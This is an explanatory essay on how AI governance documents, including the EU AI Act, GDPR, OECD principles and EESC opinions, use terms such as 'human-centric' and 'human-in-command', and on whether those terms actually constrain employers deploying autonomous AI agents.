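# Human-Centric and Human-in-Command: What AI Governance Documents Require and Whether It Constrains Autonomous Agents

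## The documents, the terms and the question

In AI policy, "human-centric AI" means artificial intelligence that serves people's welfare, dignity and rights. Governments, international organisations and expert groups use the term alongside related ones such as people-centred AI, human oversight, human control and human-in-command. A single document often contains more than one of these terms, so they are easy to mistake for synonyms. "Human-centric" describes a system's purpose without specifying who controls it, while "human-in-command" concerns control, especially who decides whether to use the system at all.

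Most of this wording is older than the AI agents it now has to cover, although its drafters had some idea that such systems were coming. In April 2019, the European Commission's policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* described AI as enabling machines "to take and implement decisions without human intervention" and predicted that this would soon be standard in phones, cars, robots and online applications. Companies now run AI agents that screen job applicants and pay bills. The open question is whether any of these phrases limits what a company may let such an agent do, and whether any has changed how a company deploys one.

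### Eight documents

The oldest of the main texts is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law of 2016. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, drafted by an expert group at the Commission's request, followed in April 2019. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, issued its *AI principles*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, in May 2019. China's National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee issued *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* in September 2021. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021.

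The Council of Europe's AI convention and the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* both date from 2024. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The Act's central rule on human oversight is *Article 14*. In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued opinions on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* presents in English.

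Several of these texts are soft law: states or firms endorse them, but no court or regulator can enforce them directly.

| Document | Date | Issuer | Legal force | Key phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 2016, applied since 2018 | European Union | Binding law | "to obtain human intervention" |
| Ethics guidelines | April 2019 | Expert group of the European Commission | Soft law | "human agency and oversight" |
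| AI Principles | May 2019, revised 2024 | OECD | Soft law | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Ethical norms | September 2021 | National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee | Names no enforcement or penalties | "always under human control" |
| Recommendation on AI ethics | November 2021 | UNESCO | Soft law | "human oversight and determination" |
| Framework convention on AI | May 2024 | Council of Europe | Treaty, for states that ratify it | "human dignity and individual autonomy" |
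| AI Act | June 2024, amended July 2026 | European Union | Binding law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" |
| Opinions on intelligent agents | May 2026 | Three Chinese government bodies (translation: Geopolitechs) | Policy guidance | "ultimate decision-making authority" |

Only the last of the eight documents is about agents, and its legal status is the hardest to determine. The Chinese government's English report describes the opinions as guidelines. A consultants' briefing, Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), calls them "high-level", which suggests that enforceable detail is still to come.

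The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In December 2026, the GDPR is therefore the only text in the table whose rule on human intervention already applies to employers in the EU.

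### Recital, principle, duty, right

The legal force of an idea depends on where it appears in a law. EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the articles that follow. *Recital 6* of the EU AI Act states that AI "should be a human-centric technology". Courts consult recitals when the meaning of an article is unclear, but a recital alone obliges nobody, so no authority can fine a company because its product is not human-centric enough.

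A principle describes how people ought to behave. Under the OECD text, those who build and run AI should put safeguards in place, including a capacity for human oversight, "in a manner appropriate to the context", which leaves much to the company's discretion. The 2019 guidelines are also principles, and the European Commission stated that they "do not create any new legal obligations".

Laws can still draw on principles. Recital 7 of the EU AI Act states that the rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 guidelines into account. Another recital lists the guidelines' seven principles, including human agency and oversight, and describes them as non-binding.

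Binding duties use "shall" instead. Under Article 14, high-risk systems "shall be designed and developed" so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, and an authority can penalise a company that falls short. But the verb alone is not a reliable test. The Chinese norms of 2021, in English translation, also use "shall comply" for all AI activities but attach no penalty. The Council of Europe convention also uses "shall" throughout, but its duties fall on states.

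An individual right belongs to the person whom the decision affects. According to the European Commission's summary of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the law allows such a decision, they can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. A company can break a design duty for years without its customers noticing, whereas a right gives the affected person something to ask for. To use that right, the person must know that a machine made the decision, which is why the GDPR also contains a right to that information.

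### What counts as an autonomous agent

EU law has no definition of an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, regard the omission as deliberate, since the AI Act regulates systems by what they do and avoids naming particular designs. They list five functions that set agents apart:

- breaking a goal into sub-tasks and choosing their order;
- calling outside tools such as databases, browsers and payment services;
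- carrying out intermediate steps without a person's approval of each;
- changing something in the outside world, for instance by sending an email or making a payment;
- checking the results and adjusting the plan.

Tool use is, for them, the critical difference from a language model that only writes text.

Other bodies define agents slightly differently. The Chinese opinions define agents as systems capable of "autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods with little supervision. These definitions have enough in common to support a working definition: an autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions, through software or machines,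 with little or no approval of each step.

The AI Act does not define agents, but according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, its existing rules on AI systems and on general-purpose models (the large models that most agents run on) apply to them. The Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary", so a company that builds an agent has little official help in applying the law. The 2026 amendment does mention "Agentic AI", under emerging technologies in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems.

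Nannini and colleagues describe agents deployed at scale in ordinary office functions in 2026. Customer-service agents look up orders and issue refunds. Coding agents write software, test it and deploy it to a trial environment. Accounts agents read invoices, check them against purchase orders and trigger payments. Recruitment agents screen CVs, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejections. Figures on adoption are harder to find. The OECD site's post cites survey data from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which nearly half of respondents use agents or plan to. That figure does not separate current users from those who only plan to use agents, and programmers are hardly typical of employers.

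### One employer, one agent, one stop button

Suppose an employer gives two of these jobs to a single agent. The agent receives 400 job applications, rejects 320 of them and books 80 interviews. It also pays the employer's supplier invoices, and one employee can stop the agent.

The agent uses the same software and stop button for both halves of its work, but the law treats the two halves differently. Recruitment is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Act's full set of requirements will cover the screening. Paying invoices is not on the list, and Nannini and colleagues consider a finance agent high-risk only if it assesses someone's creditworthiness. The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so a rejected applicant may have a right to human intervention, while a supplier that is a company has none.

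Being able to stop the agent also doesn't mean that the employee reviews its work. Reviewing the 320 rejected applications at two minutes each would take the employee 10 hours and 40 minutes.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The 2019 expert group defined three arrangements between a person and a system, and the European Commission repeated the definitions in a footnote to its policy paper.

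Human-in-the-loop means "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". On the usual reading, a person can step in at each cycle and need not change anything. *Example: the agent proposes each rejection or interview, and the employee can alter it before any email goes out, 400 times over.*

Human-on-the-loop means that humans can intervene "during the design cycle of the system" and monitor its operation. *Example: the employee helps to set the screening criteria, then watches a dashboard and pauses the agent if rejections suddenly climb.* The pause in this example reflects ordinary usage, in which the person monitoring the system can intervene while it runs. Read strictly, the 2019 wording places intervention in the design phase and includes only monitoring afterwards.

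Human-in-command, a term that the EU's advisory Economic and Social Committee had promoted since 2017, is much wider. It covers the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and the ability to decide when and how to use it. The people in command may decide not to use the system in a given situation, may set how much discretion humans keep, or may make sure that someone can override its decisions. *Example: the employer's managers let the agent book interviews and pay invoices but forbid it to reject anyone.*

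The three can't be ranked simply from strict to lax when they are applied to autonomous agents. An agent that needed a person's approval for every step would not be autonomous, and according to the footnote itself, intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Human-in-command, by contrast, can allow too much. Managers who think the matter over and decide to let the agent reject 320 people without anyone reading their applications have exercised command as the definition describes it, but have not made any applicant better off.

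If the employee with the stop button watches the agent work, the arrangement is roughly human-on-the-loop. If the employee never looks at the screen, it fits none of the three definitions, and command in the 2019 sense probably belongs to whoever approved the purchase.

The Commission's rule for systems under light supervision is that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance must be. The rule is sensible, but the Commission did not indicate how much testing would make up for 320 rejections that nobody read.

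### Five questions for every formula

These questions are more useful for comparing the formulas than how strong they sound. "Always under human control" sounds much stronger than the others, but it comes with no penalty.

1. Whom does it bind? The AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the example these are the software company and the employer. China's 2021 norms apply to anyone who manages, researches, supplies or uses AI, which is nearly everybody.

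2. What must they do? A useful check is whether an inspector could tell that they had done it. Nobody can inspect for "people at the centre". Compare Article 14's special rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces): with some exceptions for police and border authorities, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

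3. For which uses? A rule that covers hiring and leaves out invoices reaches half of what the employer's agent does.

4. Who can sanction a breach? It may be a regulator, a court or no one. For some agents even the choice of regulator depends on who built what. Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions, and national authorities supervise most of the rest.

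5. Has it changed a deployment? Evidence would be a company that added a reviewer, took away an agent's permission to send rejections, delayed a launch or withdrew a product, and did so because of the rule. The OECD reports that by May 2023 governments had registered over 1,000 policy initiatives in more than 70 jurisdictions that follow its principles. That is a count of government activity, and it could double without a single agent losing a single permission. Even a real restriction can mislead, since companies have their own reasons for caution. An employer that insists on a signature for every invoice above €10,000 may simply be afraid of paying the wrong one.

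## What "human-centric" commits anyone to

"Human-centric AI" was used as a brand name before it became a policy term. Fujitsu, the Japanese computer company, released a product called Human Centric AI Zinrai in 2015, and the European Commission used "human-centric" for its AI strategy in April 2018. By June 2019, Japan's government and the G20 had adopted either that term or "human-centred".

### Brussels and Tokyo, 2019

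In its 2019 policy paper, the European Commission came closest to explaining "human-centric" where it called AI "not an end in itself, but a tool that has to serve people", with human well-being as the ultimate aim. The Commission also wrote that AI applications should respect citizens' fundamental rights and "enhance people's abilities, not replace them".

The words about replacement are the hardest to reconcile with an autonomous agent. An agent that reads 400 job applications and rejects 320 has replaced whoever used to read them. But the Commission attached no duty to those words. It invited companies to try a checklist and send comments, and it was open about its commercial motive, saying that ethical AI would give European companies an advantage by establishing "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI".

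Japan's Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, a government body, completed its seven principles slightly earlier, in March 2019, according to the national action plan in Global NAPs' *Japan*. Under the first, the Human-Centric Principle, the use of AI "must not infringe upon the fundamental human rights" in the constitution and in international standards. AI should expand people's abilities and let them pursue their own well-being. Society should keep people from depending on AI too heavily and from using it to manipulate one another's decisions. People "must judge and decide for themselves how to use it". Systems should be user-friendly, so that they leave nobody behind.

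The Japanese council differed from the European Commission on replacement. It wrote that AI can expand human abilities "not only by replacing aspects of human labor" but also by assisting people. The two positions can be reconciled, though not easily, because replacing a task isn't quite the same as replacing an ability. A company that wants to hand its recruitment to an agent would still much rather cite the council than the Commission.

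The Japanese principles don't bind that company either. The council asked society, and "especially state legislative and administrative bodies", to pay attention to them. Even the firm-sounding sentence about people deciding for themselves concerns how to use AI, and an employer that chooses to let an agent send rejections has decided for itself. The council's wider plan also fits poorly with the "human-centric" title, because it involves people adapting to the technology at least as much as the reverse. The council wanted an "AI-Ready Society" and wrote that Japan needed to "redesign society in every way", including people's skills and the structure of industry, so that the country could use AI effectively.

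### One sentence in Article 1

With the AI Act, the term entered binding law, in the sentence that sets out the law's purpose. In the European Commission's online text, *Article 1* gives these aims:

- to make the EU's internal market work better;
- to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence";
- to ensure "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment;
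- to support innovation.

"Human-centric" describes the kind of AI whose uptake the law promotes. The sentence does not forbid other kinds of AI or require companies to do anything. The prohibitions, the requirements for high-risk systems and the transparency rules come later in the Act, and an authority would need one of those to fine the employer.

The recitals of the EU AI Act add little. Recital 1 repeats the Act's purpose and adds "in accordance with Union values". Recital 6 describes AI as "a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being", which is nearly the same wording as in the 2019 policy paper.

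*Recital 176* lists the promotion of human-centric AI among the goals that call for action at EU level. Under the rule of subsidiarity, the EU may legislate outside the fields reserved to it only where its member states cannot achieve the goal well enough by themselves. The phrase's clearest legal function is therefore to justify the EU's power to pass the law, and this places no limit on companies.

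That fits Gulotta's (2026) description of the AI Act, in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, as a means of regulating access to the European market. Companies check that their own products conform before selling them, and national authorities check them afterwards.

A purpose clause can still affect a court's decision when an article allows two readings, because judges can prefer the one that serves the stated purpose. If the employer claimed that one employee with a stop button satisfies the Act's duty of human oversight, a judge who doubted this could ask which reading of the duty better suits a law meant to promote human-centric AI. But the clause could not create a new duty, so it would not require oversight of the agent's other job, paying invoices, which is not on the high-risk list.

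### Four meanings that come apart

To use the clause this way, the judge would need to know what "human-centric" means, but the official texts use the term for at least four ideas without distinguishing them.

One commitment is to welfare. The European Commission says that, in the European approach, AI is a tool "in the service of humanity and of the public good" that should increase individual and collective well-being.

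Another commitment is respect for rights and dignity. The Commission's expert group put this at the centre of its 2019 glossary definition, which Krištofík (2026) quotes in full in *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. Under that definition, the approach tries to make human values "central to the way in which AI systems are developed" and used, by ensuring respect for fundamental rights, which the group based on human dignity. The definition also covers the natural environment, other living beings and future generations.

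A third idea comes from product design, where "human-centric" means building a system around its users. Japan's council asked for user-friendliness, and the Commission wrote in 2019 that the "overall wellbeing of the user should be central to the system's functionality".

The last idea is that humans rank above machines. This can be a moral claim, as when the expert group gave human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy", or a practical one. Gaois, an Irish terminology service, lists a 2019 definition from Germany's AI industry association under which a human can always intervene in a system or stop it.

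An agent can satisfy any one of these ideas and fail another. Take the employer's agent again:

- Suppliers used to wait six weeks for their money. The agent now pays correct invoices on the day they arrive, and small suppliers no longer borrow to cover wages. The employee with the stop button hasn't opened the dashboard since spring. Welfare has risen with nobody in control.
- The employee reviews all 400 applications and approves each decision personally. The agent marks down anyone who has spent two years out of work, and the employee thinks this is a good rule. People who left a job to look after a child or a parent lose out. Control could hardly be closer, and more of it would not help, because the person in control agrees with the machine.
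- The software company adds a screen that reads employees' faces in meetings and shows who seems bored. Managers find it delightful to use. Emotion recognition in workplaces is one of nine practices that the European Commission's *AI Act* lists as prohibited.
- The agent tells every rejected applicant that a machine made the decision, explains why, and passes each complaint to someone with the power to reverse it. The employer hires no better people than before, and everyone waits longer. The agent has respected people's rights and done nobody any good.

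A salesperson could call all four of these agents human-centric and be telling the truth each time, under a different meaning.

### Is the term empty?

Floridi (2021), who had sat on the Commission's expert group, called the term "both trivially true and dangerously ambiguous" in *The European Legislation on AI*. The paper argues that any technology ought to serve humanity, so saying this of AI is uninformative.

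Critics can go further and call the term empty, on three grounds that are each at best partly true: nobody agrees on a definition, every state endorses it, and no one can describe what would breach it.

Some supporters of the term agree with its critics that it lacks a clear definition. DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, by Carolina Aguerre and Gry Hasselbalch, grew out of work for InTouchAI.eu, a project with EU foreign-policy funding. Aguerre and Hasselbalch found that no work had yet supplied a grounding definition, although AI frameworks worldwide named the approach as their foundation. The AI Act doesn't define the term either.

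"Human-centric" has several definitions, but no agreed one. The expert group had a definition in 2019, and the German association had its own. Estévez Almenzar, Fernández Llorca and colleagues at the EU's Joint Research Centre surveyed the glossaries in policy documents in *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* (2022) and, as Krištofík reports, judged the expert group's version the most useful for policymaking. The definitions differ on whether they include control, and none is binding.

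Aguerre and Hasselbalch then tried to fill the gap themselves, with meanings in law, ethics, direction and history. Their legal meaning is circular, because it equates the human-centric approach with the EU's risk-based AI regulation, whose purpose is to promote human-centric AI. Their account of direction is much better. It includes "prioritising human welfare and flourishing over the economic success of an AI system", and an employer who keeps a cheap agent while knowing that it turns away good applicants plainly fails that standard. No article of the AI Act contains such a ranking. Article 1 lists the internal market first and innovation last, and doesn't specify which aim takes priority when they conflict.

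Nearly every state has endorsed human-centric AI. In June 2019 the G20's ministers, including those from China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States, committed themselves to a human-centred approach to AI, in principles drawn from the OECD's (Digital Watch, *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles*). Bryson (2024) observed in *Human Experience and AI Regulation* that nearly all regulatory documents on AI now mention human-centring.

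The policy analyst Sabine Muscat writes in *The EU needs a clear pitch for its human-centric approach* (PubAffairs Bruxelles) that European policymakers struggle to explain how "human-centric" differs from the "people-centred" development that China promotes. She writes that Brussels insiders are very reluctant to use China's phrase. Yet the EU's own declaration on digital rights opens with a chapter on putting people at the centre.

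Practically every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions, though, and they are full of detailed duties, so wide agreement doesn't make a text empty. The G20 principles differ because they are non-binding, so a government could sign them and change nothing. Güzelergene, Cinar and Nayir (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, found something similar when they coded five reports on AI ethics from UNESCO, the OECD and European bodies. The reports shared core values such as transparency and responsibility but diverged on how to put them into practice. The study supports the point only loosely, because its sample is small and includes no Chinese document, and the researchers were not studying the word "human-centric".

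The premise about breaches is the weakest of the three. Under the German definition, an agent that its operator can't interrupt is not human-centric, and anyone can test that by trying to interrupt it. Under the rights meaning, the face-reading screen is not human-centric. The European Commission claims that its AI Act and related measures "guarantee safety, fundamental rights and human-centric AI", a promise that would be pointless if every possible AI system counted as human-centric.

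The critics have noticed that no penalty depends on the term "human-centric". A regulator would fine the firm with the face-reading screen for breaking the ban on emotion recognition, and the fine would be the same if the EU deleted the term from Article 1. The term therefore has no legal force of its own in the Act, though the idea behind it has plenty of content, arguably too much.

### Judges and drafters

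Defenders of the purpose clause can accept all this and still argue that the clause has its effect later, when judges interpret the law and officials write the next one. This is their best reply, and it is sound in principle.

The EU's Court of Justice, however, has to interpret EU laws in line with fundamental rights, even laws that never mention them. A lawyer for a rejected job applicant would therefore turn first to the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is binding and has years of case law behind it. The lawyer would cite the undefined term "human-centric" only after that, if at all. The employer's lawyer could cite Article 1 too, since it also names uptake and innovation.

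A judgment that depended on "human-centric" would be evidence for the term's defenders, but the early cases are unlikely to produce one. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, identified two references to the Court of Justice, C-806/24 and C-245/25, as the first to invoke the Act's substantive rules. Both concern Article 86, on the right to an explanation of certain decisions, and in Smith's view neither can succeed on that basis yet.

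The term "human-centric" does not seem to constrain drafters firmly, since the same law can invoke it while weakening some protections and strengthening others. When the European Union amended the AI Act in 2026, the first recital of the amending law restated the aim of promoting human-centric AI. The law postponed the high-risk duties for recruitment systems by 16 months, which leaves job applicants with less protection in the meantime. It also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

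A better example of the phrase leading to concrete demands is *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), an opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups. The committee adopted it that October by 198 votes to 1. It wrote that trustworthy AI "presupposes that humans have control of machines". It wanted employers to consult workers before introducing AI that changes recruitment or supervision. It also wanted workers trained to stop machines in an emergency, and people free to decide differently from the system. The committee regretted that the Commission had not yet proposed specific measures on consumer rights, system security and liability.

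An inspector could check whether most of those demands were met, but not whether AI is "human-centric". However, the committee had already made several of the demands in earlier opinions, and the Commission's paper gave it an occasion to repeat them.

### Which humans?

Even a court that took the term seriously would have to decide whose interests it protects, because it covers everyone the employer's agent affects: the recruiter who uses it, the managers who bought it, the owners who profit from it, the 80 applicants who got interviews and the 320 who didn't.

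Krištofík argues that the "human" in the EU's texts is implicitly a particular figure, a rational, property-owning individual who works for a living and whose independence the machine threatens. Krištofík draws a comparison from John Williams's work on autonomous weapons, where debate about human control concentrates on the people who operate the weapon and leaves out those "living under the drones". The parallel with recruitment is fairly exact, since discussion of oversight there tends to concentrate on the employee who can stop the system rather than on the job applicants.

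Krištofík's remedy is less convincing than the diagnosis. Krištofík would give up the sharp division between human and machine and have the law treat people, AI and the environment as parts of one network, with no built-in ranking. It's hard to see how this would help a rejected job applicant, who lost out because of an employer's decision about how to hire. Giving the software a higher standing would not change that decision. Bryson makes the related point that if machines had interests at all, they would have them only because a company had designed the product that way.

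Bryson also reports that people used to contrast "human-centric" with the machines themselves, but that as international lawyers and human-rights specialists joined the debate, the contrast became corporations, or perhaps governments. That second reading would place some constraint on the employer, because it would put the applicants ahead of the employer's savings. But Article 1 doesn't contain that contrast, and a company can always answer that its managers, customers and shareholders are people too.

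Some critics also object that the term leaves out everything that isn't human. Floridi thought it sounded like a synonym for "anthropocentric" and pointed to the damage that humanity's sense of its own importance has done to the planet. His objection is partly about wording, since he considered the vision behind the draft AI Act sound, and the expert group's definition does mention nature and future generations. Krištofík finds that mention insufficient because the definition includes other living beings only as part of the "human ecosystem".

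How well the applicants are protected depends greatly on which of the four meanings a court or company picks. The user meaning protects them least, because the user of a recruitment agent is the employer. The welfare meaning lets an employer weigh the applicants' loss against other people's gain. The rights meaning protects them best, because each applicant holds those rights individually and the employer can't make up for violating them by benefiting somebody else. Aguerre and Hasselbalch's formula, that AI should benefit "humanity as a whole, and not the few", could be read against the 320 rejected applicants because they are a small group, although "the few" presumably meant the rich and powerful.

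## Human-in-command: deciding whether a machine is used at all

The term "human-centric" does not specify who is in charge of a system. In 2017, two years before the Commission's expert group published its guidelines, the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) tried to settle that question by calling for a "human-in-command" approach to AI.

### The 2017 opinion

The EESC's official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists the Committee's first opinion on AI, dated 31 May 2017, as an own-initiative opinion, meaning that no EU institution had requested it. Members passed it by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to the Polish edition, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017).

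Under the one-sentence recommendation on command, developers should build AI responsibly, safely and to a useful end. The English wording that the EESC reused in a January 2019 position paper also includes the condition that "people retain control over these machines at all times". Read literally, this is a demanding standard of technical control. Even an agent that screens job applications overnight, while everyone who could stop it is asleep, seems to fall short of it.

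Catelijne Muller, the Dutch member who drafted the opinion, wanted the phrase to cover more than that. In the EESC press statement *Artificial Intelligence*, she said that humans should also be "in command of if, when and how AI is used". Her examples were choices for a society: whether people want AI to do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions, and whether they will accept AI that may endanger their safety, privacy or autonomy.

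The opinion makes the same point more drily. The EESC wrote that someone must establish which decisions people may hand to AI, which they may not, and when a human should or must intervene, but it did not say who should decide this. It answered the "if" question itself in two cases. It backed a ban on autonomous weapons, and it opposed giving robots or AI legal personality, partly because that would weaken the incentive to prevent harm that liability law creates.

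Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports that Muller also wanted the degree of risk to determine whether a person or a machine makes a decision, with people making the high-risk ones. Under that rule, the employer's agent could probably keep paying invoices, but a person would have to decide on the 400 applicants if hiring counts as high-risk, as it later did in the AI Act.

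### Why trade unionists wanted it

Muller belonged to the Committee's Workers' Group, whose members come from national trade unions. One newspaper report, City AM's *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society*, credited the whole opinion to that group. But only three members voted against it, so the employers' members can't have opposed it as a bloc.

Many of the EESC's worries in 2017 were about work. Employers could use AI to track their staff, and algorithms were already defining and allocating jobs with no human involved. Workers might lose important skills or end up with a string of badly paid mini-tasks. Forecasts of job losses over the following 20 years ranged from 5% to 100%. Muller thought AI was more likely to take over parts of jobs than whole jobs.

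A stop button does not help with any of this, because an agent that takes over half of a recruiter's job has not malfunctioned. The recruiter's union has most influence before the employer signs the contract, which is presumably why a trade unionist would insist on deciding whether a machine is used as well as how. The EESC argued that technology does not take control of people, and that governments and the social partners (employers' organisations and trade unions) can determine how AI enters the workplace and should use that power fully.

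Elsewhere the opinion uses the term much more narrowly. The Committee wanted workers to help develop the systems they would work with, so that each worker would keep enough autonomy, control and pleasure in the job. It put "human-in-command" in brackets after that passage. So the human in command might be the public, a union negotiator or an individual employee.

### A stop button and a vote

The formula combines two powers that different people can hold. The first, authority over a running system, is the power to pause, correct or override it. The second, authority over adoption, is the power to decide whether to use the system, and for which tasks. The Committee's later demands include both. In 2018, the EESC's *Artificial intelligence* asked for stronger duties to inform and consult workers when an employer deploys AI, and in 2019 the Committee wanted workers trained to stop machines in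 an emergency.

*Example 1: the employee has a stop button and no say in adoption.* The agent has processed 250 of the 400 applications and sent 200 rejections when the employee notices that it marks down anyone who has spent time out of work. The employee stops it, but the 200 rejections stand, and the remaining 150 applicants are protected only until the next morning, when a manager restarts the agent with the same criteria. Stopping the agent also halts supplier payments, which it handles too, so the accounts department will ask for an explanation.

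*Example 2: the works council has a say in adoption but cannot stop the agent.* A works council is a body that employees elect to represent them in dealings with management. This one agrees to the purchase on condition that the agent may pay invoices and book interviews, but only a person may reject an applicant. The restriction has a real effect, because someone has to spend more than a working day reading the applications that the agent would have rejected. A month later, the software company updates the agent, which begins to put people with career gaps at the bottom of the list. The agent doesn't reject them, but it never offers them an interview, and the council hears about this at its next meeting, if at all.

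The council in the second example has more power than the employee in the first because it changed what the agent may do to every applicant, not only those still waiting. But its decision covered only the agent as it worked on the day of the vote. Authority over adoption also requires someone to monitor the system afterwards and be able to reopen the decision, which the 2017 opinion doesn't provide for.

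Neither example gives the applicants any authority. Works councils represent a company's current employees, who might not object strongly to a rule that screens out strangers.

### What became of it in the AI Act

Agence Europe's *EESC calls for safeguards on AI and interaction between human beings* (2018) reported that in October 2018 the Committee pressed the Commission to define the relationship between humans and machines in its coming ethics guidelines, so that people would not become subordinate to machines. Muller also sat on the expert group that wrote those guidelines. The guidelines, published the following April, define human-in-command to include the decision not to use a system at all.

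That part of the idea then faded. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the drafting history through the Commission's White Paper of 2020, which gave four examples of oversight:

- a person reviews and validates the system's output before it takes effect;
- the output takes effect at once, and a person can review and revise it afterwards;
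- a person monitors the system while it runs and can intervene or switch it off;
- the designers build in limits, so that in some conditions the system hands the decision to a person.

All four items on the White Paper's list assume that somebody has already decided to use the system. The list was not exhaustive, and in a 2021 planning document the Commission went further for law enforcement, migration and asylum, where it wanted AI never to make decisions on its own. But the draft AI Act of the same year followed the White Paper's pattern and set requirements for how high-risk systems should work.

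The Committee welcomed the draft but criticized it on this point. In *AI in Europe*, the EESC's statement on its September 2021 opinions, Muller said that the draft "lacks notions such as the human prerogative of decision making". The Committee thought the draft was based on the premise that AI could largely replace human decisions once it met the requirements. It also warned that listing high-risk uses can make them look normal. Employers would be allowed to use AI to score workers, and even to fire them, as long as they met the draft's requirements.

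The European Parliament took up some of these concerns in its amendments of 14 June 2023, which included a new article under which everyone covered by the Act "shall make their best efforts" to follow six general principles. The first, human agency and oversight, was that AI should be a tool that serves people, respects their dignity and autonomy, and works in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee.

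Recital 27 of the enacted law includes nearly the same description as one of the non-binding principles of 2019, but not the duty to make best efforts. Losing that duty may matter less than it seems, because a company could have argued for years about what its "best efforts" were. Parliament's article also covered only the control of systems in use, not the decision to adopt them. Neither Recital 27 nor Article 14, the Act's rule on oversight, contains the phrase "human-in-command".

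Parliament lost more on a less noticed amendment, which would have required employers to consult workers' representatives, with a view to reaching an agreement, before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Article 26, as enacted in 2024, requires employers only to inform the representatives and the affected workers, so an employer can meet this requirement even if all of them object. National laws on consultation still apply, and the Act allows member states and collective agreements to give workers stronger protection.

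The Act does contain one strong form of authority over adoption, its list of prohibited practices. Legislators have barred employers from using emotion recognition on their staff, except for medical or safety reasons. That is close to what Muller meant when she said it was "up to us" to decide. For everything the Act permits, including the recruitment agent, it largely leaves the decision to the employer.

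### Agreements at work

In June 2020, European employers and unions signed their own framework agreement on digitalisation (European Social Partners, 2020), with a chapter on "the human in control principle" that uses "control" rather than "command". According to a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, the principle is that AI systems should keep humans in control and be safe, fair and transparent. Where employers use AI in decisions such as recruitment or dismissal, an affected worker can ask for human intervention or contest the decision.

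That is mostly authority over a running system, but the agreement also sets out a joint process in which management and workers' representatives examine new technology, choose measures and review them. Senatori (2020), a labour lawyer, considers this procedural approach one of the agreement's most promising innovations. The process comes closer than anything else in the EU-level texts to giving workers a regular say in adoption, but it does not give them a veto.

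The agreement commits the national members of three employers' organisations (BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP) and of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) to carry it out themselves. It is an autonomous agreement, so it has no EU directive behind it, and its effect on the employer in the example depends on what the associations in that employer's country did with it. ETUC's *European Social Partners Framework Agreement on Digitalisation Interpretation Guide* (2022) dates the negotiations from June 2019 to March 2020, well before office agents of the present kind existed. Unions and employers drew up a separate text for central government workplaces, TUNED and EUPAE's *SDC CGA Framework agreement digitalisation* (2022), which has its own clause on AI.

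National law can go much further. Germany's Works Constitution Act requires employers to get the works council's consent to their guidelines for selecting recruits, and since 2021 this has expressly applied when AI helps to draw up the guidelines. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The Act sets out this procedure without relying on the word "command".

At EU level, both sides now claim the phrase. When the Committee later adopted an opinion on AI at work, the Employers' Group answered with a counter-opinion, which lost by 112 votes to 136 with 11 abstentions. The group's president, Stefano Mallia, argued that the EU should fully enforce its existing, wide legal framework, "ensuring that the 'human in command' principle is followed", according to the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group Lodges Counter-Opinion*.

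The ETUC uses the same words to demand a new law. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, on the day Parliament voted on amending the AI Act, the ETUC called for the forthcoming Quality Jobs Act to include "the human in command principle", which it described as a right for workers "to challenge and overturn automated decisions". It separately asked for mandatory trade union involvement when AI is introduced in a workplace. A right to overturn decisions would do far more than the phrase alone, but it is still only a demand. Platform work has its own directive. Elsewhere, EU law on managing staff by algorithm is still mostly the general law on data protection, safety and AI.

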